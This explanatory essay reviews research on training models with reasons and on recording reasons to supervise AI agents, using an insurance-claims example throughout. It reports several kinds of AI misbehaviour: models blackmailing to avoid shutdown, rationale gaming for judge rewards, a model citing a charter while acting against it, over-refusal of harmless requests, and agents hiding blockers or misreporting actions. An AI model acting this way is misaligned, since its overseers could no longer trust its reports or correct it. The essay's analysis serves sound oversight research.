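Early researchers often put the decision before the reasons because this had given more accurate answers. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) used this order in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* to train six small language models on answers with human-written reasons. They wanted to know whether the reasons would make the models rely less on spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to predict the right answer in the training data, as the size of a claim might. In one task, the models had to say whether one sentence contradicted another, followed from it or did neither. Sentences containing "nobody" were unusually likely to be contradictions, so a model could do well just by looking for that word. The researchers tested the models on examples where such shortcuts fail.

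Training on the reasons tended to help when there were few training examples and to hurt when there were many, although the results varied between models and tasks. Because the models gave the answer before the reason, any benefit must have come through the shared weights. Decision-first training can therefore change how a model decides, possibly for the worse. The largest of these models had 774 million parameters, very small by today's standards, and larger models benefited more than smaller ones of the same type.

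In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 18 tasks, once on answers alone and once on reasons followed by answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the reasons, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. Adding reasons raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four maths datasets, and also raised it on two sets of science questions. It lowered accuracy on 11 of the other 12 tasks, which included judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases.

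Training on reasons generally helped more on harder tasks. Two measures of difficulty predicted the gain: how badly the model did when trained on answers alone, and how long its reasons were before any fine-tuning. The length of GPT-3.5's reasons did not predict it. One likely explanation is that a model needs to write out intermediate steps to do arithmetic, but not to recognise a paraphrase. The study did not test expert work such as sorting news articles as Bridgewater's investors do, but that task may be more like recognising a paraphrase, so adding reasons might not help a model learn it, and could even hurt.

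Reasons more often improved the models' calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and did so on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five where it improved most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.06. Better calibration would help an insurer that wants to send doubtful claims to a person. The models are old, but Zhu and colleagues still found that reasons hurt performance on some tasks when they tried other models and reasons from stronger writers.

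Cohen and Hope (2026), in *MUSE*, used material closer to expert work. They collected 32,557 technical problems from research papers, each with the solution the researchers chose and their stated reason for it. They trained two models to go either straight from the problem to the solution, or from the problem to the reason and then to the solution. GPT-5 scored the models' solutions to 156 new problems from 1 to 10. These are the scores for one of the models, Qwen3-32B:

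| | Before this training | Trained on solutions | Trained on reasons and solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.21 | 3.09 | 3.80 |
| Technical detail | 4.53 | 3.22 | 4.05 |
| Feasibility | 7.21 | 6.89 | 7.18 |

For one model, training on solutions with reasons clearly beat training on solutions alone. But the model had scored higher before either kind of training, so adding reasons only reduced the drop in its score. For the other model, a version of DeepSeek's R1, adding reasons made no significant difference.

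Better reasons might have helped more. GPT-4o wrote each reason from a paragraph of the paper, and a check before release found that the reason was distinct from the solution in only 15.5% of records. In the others, the reason overlapped with the solution, as when a claims handler says she paid a claim because paying it was the right decision. Cohen and Hope had another model separate the reasons from the solutions. In a later audit, a language model judged that 74.3% of the reasons were the researchers' own justification.

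### Demonstrations and explanations

None of these studies directly tested the situation the insurer worries about most, in which two rules agree on every past case. AI companies face a version of this problem when they train a model to behave well, because they can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation where the model will be used.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with models that misbehaved in invented scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of such tests. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses under instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training.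 Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they cut the datasets to equal size.

Training on a different dataset worked as well as training on the largest of these, with about 1/28 of the text. Its examples show a user facing an ethical dilemma and the assistant giving reasoned advice. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, about 19 times as high as with it.

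This is the most striking evidence that explanations teach more than demonstrations do. But the reasons were probably not the only difference between the better responses and the others, since rewriting advice to fit a set of principles can also improve the advice. In addition, a model wrote the reasons to explain its advice to a user, not to record how anybody had decided. They only had to be good reasons. That would be enough for an insurer that wants a model to follow company policy, but not for one that wants to reproduce a particular handler's judgement.

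#### A controlled test

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the same idea on a much simpler habit. They trained a small model on maths problems in which the final answer always appeared in a box. Two rules fit these examples: box the answers to maths problems, or box every answer. The researchers then asked the model for things like gift advice.

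| What the training examples contained | Boxed answers to non-maths questions |
| --- | --- |
| Boxed maths answers alone | 10.3% |
| The same, after a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, after a sentence saying that this is one question from a larger set | 62.5% |

A sentence that had nothing to do with boxes produced more than half of the gain, and the researchers don't know why. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, down to 21.5%. This comparison suggests that the content of the reason doesn't account for the whole gain.

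The researchers also left the boxed answer out of the training target, so the model was trained to write the reason but not directly trained to produce the box. It still boxed 97.4% of its answers to other questions. In the notation above, training p(r|x) was enough, because the model already tended to follow the reason it had just written. But the "reason" here states the whole rule. If a handler notes only that the customer was in hospital, the model has to work out which other cases that excuse covers.

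De la Fuente and Conmy also trained a model to show concern for animal welfare, using explanations that either GPT-4.1 or the model itself had rewritten from the same first drafts. GPT-4.1's versions produced stronger concern but did more damage to the model's scores on difficult science questions. In a separate experiment, mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated questions prevented most of this kind of damage. An insurer might have the same problem with handlers' notes, which also aren't in the model's own style, but the researchers did not test text written by people.

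#### Reasons in advance

A company can also train a model on the reasons before training it on any decisions. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed the principles they should follow, then fine-tuned them on examples. In a toy example, one model was trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a belief in affordable goods, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to a preference for American goods. Both were then fine-tuned on the same conversations expressing those cheese preferences. Each model applied the value from its own documents to things other than cheese.

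For the insurer, this would mean giving the model a company manual that explains why illness excuses late filing, then an archive that fits both rules. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested how reliably this kind of approach works. Its models chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. They could follow a charter with seven rules or pick the cheapest ship. One model trained first on a large set of documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, then on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest cost led to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

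The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2%, with ones that broke the charter to save money. A model trained on this mixture followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The other 8,028 decisions fitted both motives, so they gave the model no evidence about which to follow, which makes the result less surprising. Still, it is a reason for caution about relying on notes to settle which motive a model learns. If handlers sometimes paid healthy customers' small claims and refused sick customers' large ones, a model might learn the limit rule from those few decisions while still citing illness in its explanations. An interviewer who asked how it treats late claims would then be given the company's policy instead of the limit rule.

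In another experiment, Baines and colleagues let a model reason before choosing and trained it with rewards on decisions that fitted both motives. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word while narrowing its options, then chose the cheapest ship anyway. A model may therefore not act on its reasons even when it writes them first.

The documents had some effect where examples were missing. In one test, the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the seven rules. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. The benefit was smaller when the documents described those two rules without giving examples of anyone following them.

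The companies' results also conflict. Anthropic's researchers found that the benefit of such documents survived later training with rewards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. The companies used different models and documents, so either result could be the exception.

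### Reasons that a model supplies

When old decisions have no recorded reasons, a model can cheaply generate reconstructed ones. Two systems from 2026 do this in quite different ways.

#### LeAct

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, wanted a language model to learn from experts that act without explaining themselves, such as programs that play poker almost perfectly. The model being trained, called the student, sees a situation and a rough description of the expert's move, for example that it mostly folds. It writes eight possible explanations. The researchers score each one by how much it raises the probability that the student itself would give to the expert's move:

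score = log p(y|x,r) − log p(y|x)

To estimate p(y|x), the student also reasons about the situation several times without seeing the expert's move. It then keeps the two highest-scoring explanations, provided their scores are above zero, and trains on each of them followed by the expert's move. The process runs for up to three rounds.

Applied to the late claim, suppose the student would give "pay" a probability of 0.40 on its own. The figures below are invented.

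| Proposed explanation | Probability of "pay" after reading it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim is under the handler's limit | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The customer was in hospital | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| She has held the policy for eleven years | 0.36 | −0.11 |

The student discards the third explanation and trains on the other two. Those two make the payment easier for it to predict, but the scores can't show which explanation is true of the handler, so the student may learn both rules.

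The method works well for its intended purpose. The researchers tested the student on a simplified poker game with card ranks it had not met in training, and measured how far its choices were from the expert program's. The distance was 0.72, compared with 2.11 for a model trained on moves alone and 2.07 for one that trained on its own reasoning without first seeing the expert's move. On unfamiliar block-stacking tasks, where the expert moves came from other AI models, the student placed 58% of the blocks correctly and the model trained on moves alone placed 40%. The researchers used a simpler score there, based on whether the moves matched. Selecting explanations at random gave worse results in poker, so the scoring contributes. In the smallest game, a model could simply memorise the right moves.

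A poker program calculates its moves and has no verbal reasons for the student to get wrong. Its moves are also close to the best available, so the student only has to explain why they are good. But a handler may pay a claim for a bad reason or by mistake, and the student would still try to explain why paying it was right.

#### PinSieve

*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Pinterest uses to find low-quality content. The system scores items that simpler software can't settle, passes those with low scores automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. For its training data, a separate model wrote a reason for each label a reviewer had given. The reason had to agree with the label and mention only evidence visible in the item.

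In a test on past data, the best version without reasons passed 42.93% of items automatically and missed 9.59% of the low-quality ones. Adding reasons raised automatic passes to 46.90% and lowered the miss rate to 8.71%. Pinterest also reported gains in live use, but it measured them by comparing the whole system with its predecessor, so they don't show what the reasons contributed. The researchers also didn't report a comparison with irrelevant text, which had a large effect in the boxing experiment.

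The live system never shows anyone a reason. It takes its score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at a fixed point in its output, which suggests that it was trained to output its decision before the explanation. If so, this is another case in which training on reasons improved decisions by changing the weights used for both. For Pinterest, it doesn't matter whether the reasons match the ones the reviewers actually had, as long as the scores get better.

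#### What "faithful" means here

Pinterest also reviewed a sample of the generated reasons and judged 92.2% of them faithful. The possible verdicts included "confabulation" and "forced rationalization", so the company knew that a model can invent a reason to fit a label. But the review compared each reason only with the item and the label, not with the reviewer's own reason.

Suppose a reviewer rejects a picture because it is blurred, and the model writes, also correctly, that text covers half of it. The model's reason would pass the review because it cites visible evidence and supports the label, but it isn't why the reviewer rejected the picture. The 92.2% therefore measures whether the reasons were plausible and supported by evidence, but not whether they were faithful to the reviewers' own reasons.

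To find that out, Pinterest could have asked reviewers for their reasons on a random sample of items as they worked, and compared these with the model's. Reviewers can be wrong about their own reasons, so Pinterest could also have changed the picture to see whether the decision changed. Without such evidence, calling the model's reasons "faithful" can only mean that they fit the item.

Of the reasons the review flagged, 44.4% seemed to go with a wrong label, which is about 3.5% of the whole sample. When a model's justification for a decision is strained, the decision may be a mistake. This only works if the model is poor at justifying decisions, because a better one might write a convincing reason for the wrong label too.

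### Rewarding convincing reasons

Developers can also have a judge, either a person or another model, score the reasons a model writes and use the scores as rewards. This can lead to rationale gaming. Suppose a model pays claims by the limit rule, and the judge gives 2 out of 10 to the note "Under the limit" and 9 to "Customer in hospital, documents checked". The judge is scoring the note's description of the file, not how the model reached its decision, so the model can earn a higher reward by changing only the note. Training will make the higher-scoring kind of note more common, even if nobody intends this. The model still pays the same claims, but its notes no longer show that it uses the limit rule.

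High scores can be misleading even before a model learns to game them. Anthropic's researchers got worse results when they selected training responses using a model that predicts which answers people will prefer than when they selected responses in which the assistant behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues think the scoring model was a poor measure of good behaviour in those scenarios.

#### Rewarding accurate explanations

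A developer can instead reward a model for explanations that predict its behaviour. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and separately gave it a request of that type. Judges scored whether the response fitted the rule the model had stated. The researchers could use this score to train the explanation, the behaviour or both.

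After the first model's explanations were trained, another model used them to write requests that the first model should refuse. The first model refused 92% of these requests, compared with 36% before the training. The explanations also improved from −0.09 to 0.81 on the measure of gain used earlier for predicting a handler's decisions, where 1 is perfect.

Training the behaviour to match the explanations cut the model's failures on a test of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but the model also refused about 10% of harmless requests, and its explanations became no better at predicting what it would do. Training both at once gave results in between, with a gain of 0.66 and a failure rate of 3.5%.

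This reward can be gamed as well. The models tended to settle on rules such as "be safe", which fit almost anything they did. A claims agent could do the same with "I pay deserving claims". Another way to be perfectly consistent is to promise to refuse everything and then do so. The researchers took several precautions:

- They asked the model to state what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions.
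- They used judges with conflicting ethical outlooks, who were likely to disagree about whether a response fitted a vague rule.
- When training behaviour, they penalised refusals that the stated rule did not call for.

The training data also has to include cases on both sides of a rule. A second model complied with almost every request, so its rules about refusing were hardly tested. The insurer would have the same problem if nobody in its archive had ever refused a sick customer. Pres and colleagues also warn that this training could discourage a model from using strategies that work but are hard to put into words, and those strategies may include much of what makes an expert worth copying.

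#### Explanations that keep up with the model

Further training can change how a model behaves and leave its explanations out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied models that learned to say how their answer would change if a cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question, were removed. The researchers got the correct explanations by removing the cue and rerunning the original model. They then trained the model on these explanations while keeping its other behaviour close to the original.

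The model's behaviour still shifted somewhat during training. Where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it usually gave the one that fitted its new behaviour, even though its training examples described its old behaviour. It did so 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgements of people's personal stories and 63% for refusals. When the researchers did not hold its behaviour steady, its explanations fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own.

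The effect appeared even when the researchers deliberately made some of the training explanations wrong, as long as at least about 70% matched the model's current behaviour. They also trained the model on another model's explanations, which agreed with its own in only 53% of cases. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but it still described itself better than it described the other model. So 70% is probably not a general threshold, and the kind of error may matter as much as the number of errors.

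An insurer could use this approach to train a claims agent to report whether it would still have paid a claim without the hospital letter. The explanations would come from experiments on the agent itself, so the insurer wouldn't need handlers' notes, but it would learn nothing about why the handlers had paid. In the researchers' experiments, each model also learned about only one kind of cue, which the researchers had chosen in advance. A claims file contains many cues, and nobody knows beforehand which ones the agent will use.

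## Using recorded reasons to supervise AI agents

The insurer can keep its handlers' notes in a searchable archive, whether or not it also trains an agent on them. The agent can then look up old decisions before it acts, and people can check its work against what experienced handlers said.

Suppose the insurer gives late claims to an agent. A customer claims £1,500 for a boiler leak on day 71 and encloses a letter from a hospital. The agent searches the archive and finds the £1,800 payment for the burst pipe, with the handler's note that the earlier customer had been in hospital for most of the filing period. It proposes to pay and gives the reason "Customer in hospital".

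The handler who has to approve the proposal considers whether her colleagues would have paid this claim and whether they would have accepted this reason. The proposal looks fine until she opens the letter, which lists six one-hour outpatient appointments. The earlier customer had spent weeks in hospital.

She refuses the claim and writes down why. The insurer can turn her correction into a rule for the agent, such as "Hospital treatment excuses late filing only if it kept the customer from filing". Without her reason, the agent might conclude that the insurer doesn't pay for boilers. The insurer can also save the claim and the correct answer as a test, and rerun the test whenever somebody changes the agent. The reason also shows which facts to vary in further tests. If the letter described a seven-week stay, for example, the agent should pay.

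### What goes into a decision trace

Investors and software companies have been promoting a version of this since December 2025, when the venture capital firm Foundation Capital set out the idea in *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*. Foundation Capital, which invests in start-ups, argues that they are better placed than established software firms to build such systems.

Foundation Capital's main example is an agent that proposes a 20% discount to keep a customer, although policy allows only 10% unless poor service justifies more. The agent finds three serious outages, an open complaint from the customer threatening to cancel, and an earlier deal in which a vice-president approved a similar exception. The finance department approves the discount, but the sales database records only "20% discount". A decision trace would also record the policy, the evidence for an exception, the earlier deal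 and the finance department's approval. If the company links traces that share customers, policies or approvers, the result is what Foundation Capital calls a context graph, which agents can search for precedents.

Vendors list slightly different fields. For the boiler claim, a fairly full trace might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Claim for £1,500, filed on day 71 | Claims system |
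| Context | Policy wording in force, hospital letter, one earlier claim | Log of what the agent opened |
| Proposal | Pay as an exception | Agent |
| Agent's reason | "Customer in hospital" | Agent |
| Resolution | Refused | Handler |
| Handler's reason | "Outpatient visits only, could have filed" | Handler, if she types one |
| Outcome | Customer did not appeal | Somebody who checks months later |

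*DNative-Twin* (2026), a paper on reconstructing agents' decisions, also proposes recording who had authority to approve the payment and the state of the agent's tools at the time. A reviewer can then tell a bad decision from a reasonable one that relied on a file that has since changed.

Foundation Capital wants software to save the trace at "commit time", the moment the decision takes effect. It argues that a database that receives only the result can't recover the context afterwards. This makes sense for the inputs to the decision, and a reason written before anyone knows the outcome is free of hindsight. But the approver may be in a hurry at that moment, like the doctors who typed "CCCC" to get past a warning.

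Jim Bennett and Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, suggest capturing people's judgement without asking them to document it, because "they will not". They would instead use a person's edits and rejections of an agent's proposals as the record. Like Meta's recordings, this would capture the intervention but not the reason. In their example, a reviewer rejects a supplier because its quotes always rise by 30% to 40%, and somebody would still have to write that reason down.

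Approvals create the same problem as notes that an AI scribe drafts and a doctor signs. If the handler approves a payment with one click, the trace records her decision next to a reason the agent wrote, and the next agent to search the archive could mistake that reason for an expert's.

A trace can also record a tidy reason that doesn't fit the decision. Stegeman's *What are decision traces in a context graph*, written for the database company Neo4j, opens with a compliance officer asking why an agent approved a refund outside the standard period. The sample trace records that the agent confirmed the order was within the 30-day limit, which can't be why it made an exception. This is probably a mistake in the article, but an auditor could find the same mismatch in a real trace. The sample code also marks the refund as a success as soon as the agent approves it, long before anyone could know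 whether the approval was right.

None of these three pages, all by vendors or investors, reports a measured improvement. Bennett and Voss say that the full loop, from recorded corrections to a better agent, "has not been demonstrated end-to-end yet".

*We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, from the advisory firm Forrester, disputes how new the idea is, pointing to architecture decision records and tools that reconstruct how staff handled an outage. It argues that companies struggle to keep such records accurate, and that storing them was never the difficult part. It also notes that people often settle pricing exceptions and credit overrides by phone or in a hallway, where no software records them.

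### Corrections as rules

*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, Georgian AI Lab, 2026) has the best measurements so far. Its 71 scenarios are for agents that do financial analysis or customer support. In each, the agent first works on one company and receives corrections or makes mistakes it could learn from. It then gets a request about a different company, so it has to apply the lesson and not just repeat it.

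An agent with no memory of the earlier session scored 10% on average. Searching the earlier session for relevant passages and giving them to the agent raised the score to 55%. In the best system, a model rewrote each correction as a short command and linked it to the point in the work where it would have prevented the mistake. The agent then scored 95%, with about a tenth as much added text. Five other models scored between 93% and 97% with the same system.

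The best system differed from plain search in several ways, so the researchers can't tell how much of the gain came from phrasing corrections as commands. They also built the systems, scenarios and scoring criteria themselves, which makes the 95% less impressive than the same score on someone else's test.

They then added a one-sentence justification to each rule. Scores stayed level or fell slightly on every model they tested. They report that a model given the reason for a rule evaluates the rule and sometimes overrides it.

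This counts against the idea that agents will follow rules better if they know the reasons. But most of the scenarios reward an agent for obeying. If the rule is "Pay late claims from hospital patients" and the reason is "because they could not file", an agent that overrides the rule for the outpatient is doing what the handlers would want. An insurer might leave reasons out of rules that allow no exceptions and include them where it expects unfamiliar cases, though nobody has tested this on claims.

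The system also has to choose between rules when people's corrections conflict. It first applies the rule of the person making the request, then the rule with more corrections behind it. If neither test decides between the rules, it gives the agent no rule. This works well for personal preferences such as how to format a table. At the insurer, though, an agent working for a handler who pays by the limit rule would follow that rule too, so two customers with identical claims could get different answers.

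### When a precedent misleads

#### Exceptions that spread

Foundation Capital presents the chance to "turn exceptions into precedent" as a benefit, and it can be if the company wants to treat the next such case the same way. But a handler who makes an exception may not intend to change the rule.

Suppose the agent treats the payment on day 74 as a precedent for paying a claim made on day 80, then treats the day 80 payment as a precedent for a claim made on day 86. After ten such steps it is paying claims made on day 134, though nobody has decided to extend the 60-day deadline. Each time, the agent can cite a real precedent that differs by only six days. The insurer could prevent this by letting the agent cite only decisions that people made, and by having handlers say whether an exception should count as a precedent.

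The archive may also contain too many exceptions, so the insurer needs to record ordinary refusals as well. Foundation Capital disagrees, writing that routine decisions don't need this kind of record. Suppose handlers refused 90 late claims last year under the ordinary deadline and paid 10 as exceptions, but recorded traces only for the exceptions. If the agent retrieves the three most similar traces, as in Neo4j's sample code, it will find three payments and no refusals.

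#### Reasons that outlive a policy

Perhaps the insurer accepted hospital stays because customers then had to post a signed form. It now takes claims by phone, so many patients could file from bed. The old note is still accurate, but it no longer justifies paying.

Forrester warns that unless somebody maintains the records, "agents learn from stale precedents". One of the unsolved problems listed in *Agentic Context Management* (2026) is knowing when a past decision has been superseded. If the insurer saves the version of the policy with each decision, it can find every payment made under the old wording, but it can't tell from the version alone which of those payments it would still make.

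If the handlers had written "could not post the form from hospital", the insurer could search for those words and retire the precedents. But they wrote only that the customer was in hospital. They had no reason to mention the form, since everybody in the office knew about it.

#### Cases that only look alike

Search software often converts texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with related meanings. The files on the seven-week stay and the six outpatient appointments would probably get similar lists, because both mention a hospital, a late claim and water damage. The software can't distinguish details that matter, such as the nights spent in hospital, from those that don't, such as the type of leak.

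The same search can miss guidance that does apply. Vahdat and Vaezipoor give the example of an instruction to put "USD" next to amounts of money, which has nothing in common with a request about a particular company. They had to handle such rules separately.

Giving an agent a rule that doesn't fit the case can be worse than giving it no rule. One scenario tested whether a rule would spread to a case it didn't fit. The agent always behaved correctly without memory, but it scored 40% with plain search and zero with three more elaborate kinds of memory. Only the final system, which gives the agent no rule when nothing needs to change, brought the score back to 100%.

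### Corrections nobody makes

The handler could correct the boiler claim because she saw it. Suppose the agent deals with 1,000 late claims a month and sends only the 100 above £2,000 to people for review. People will correct only large claims. If the agent is wrongly paying 45 of the 900 small ones, the log will not show those errors, and a test set built from the log will not test for them.

The insurer could have handlers review a random sample of small claims. With 45 bad payments among 900 claims, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about one time in 14, provided that the handlers recognise the bad payments they see. A sample of that size would probably reveal the problem but give only a rough idea of how large it is.

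Reviewers may also stop looking closely. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. They cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They also worry that careless approvals could feed back into training. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but the risk to the insurer is clear because an approval that took two seconds looks the same in the log as one that followed a phone call to the hospital.

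More specific corrections would at least make better use of the claims that people do examine. *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reviewers mark which part of an agent's reasoning is wrong, such as an assumption, missing information or an overlooked consequence. For the boiler claim, the handler would mark the assumption that any hospital letter means a hospital stay. The proposal is untested, and reviewers could choose from a list of error types as carelessly as from other drop-down lists.

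### Whether reasons help people catch errors

The handler caught the agent's mistake by opening the letter. She might instead have read only "Customer in hospital" and approved the claim. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether an AI's reasons help people spot its errors or just make them more willing to agree with it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people eight hard science and maths problems along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

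| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The researchers conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support this only weakly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and accepted many more of the right ones. In the group that saw no explanation, 47.3% of accepted answers were wrong, the highest share of any group.

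People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, and a gap like the one between 54.2% and 46.9% would appear by chance nearly a third of the time. This approach is still worth trying at the insurer, because an agent that had to argue against paying might have mentioned that the customer went home after each appointment.

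Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, and 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which the AI had produced while working on the problem. They therefore found the reconstructed reasons more helpful than the traces, although the traces may not be faithful accounts either.

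Explanations did better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer still found the correct one 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% with an explanation written by AI and 36.2% with one written by an expert. With the AI's explanations, people got 72.5% of all questions right, more than with any other kind of help and more than the AI alone.

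On visual puzzles, however, people who read the AI's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, the lowest of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. In a separate study of 27 people, seeing an explanation after the AI's answer made them more confident but no more accurate.

The format in which reasons are shown also affects how well people catch an AI's errors. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, showed 204 people the same AI reasoning either as text or as a diagram of claims, supporting points and objections, much like the engineers' lists of issues and arguments. On verbal problems, people shown the diagram followed the AI's wrong answers less often than people shown text, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 on hard questions. On visual puzzles, people shown the diagram corrected 23 percentage points fewer of the AI's errors.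 For both kinds of problem, people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse results. Everyone saw reasons, so the study can't show whether either format was better than giving no reasons.

One explanation for these results is that reasons help when the reader can check them against something. A logic question contains everything needed to find the flaw in an argument. A sentence about a pattern of shapes is harder to check, and Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't check the answers. If this explanation is right, reasons can help the handler, but only if she opens the letter in the file and checks them against it.

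#### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to review than a single answer because a mistake can occur at any step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result.

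The researchers then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but their added confidence is worrying. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A handler might likewise approve the boiler claim because checking for a hospital letter is sensible.

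In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced programs with hidden faults. They were often highly confident when they missed the faults. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

None of these experiments gave reviewers experts' reasons from earlier, similar cases, which is what the insurer has in mind. These reasons might give a handler an independent check on the agent's reason. They might also make a bad proposal look better, since a reason like "Customer in hospital" appears in many old files.

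### What the agent leaves out

A reviewer who relies on the agent's account also needs that account to include what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

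Suppose the claims agent can't open the hospital letter. It relies on the customer's statement in the claim form, proposes to pay and gives the reason as "Customer in hospital". A reviewer who compares this with the handlers' notes will find that it matches. The reviewer can use those notes to check whether the reason is acceptable, but not whether the agent had evidence for it.

The part of the trace that the agent doesn't write is more useful here. If the insurer's software logs every file the agent tries to open, it can automatically hold any payment whose reason cites a letter the agent never opened. This check wouldn't have stopped the boiler claim, because it can't detect that the agent misread a letter it did open.

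The log has to come from the system where the action took place. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, a participant was using an agent to order food. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the shopping cart, and the participant believed this, although the cart contained only two.
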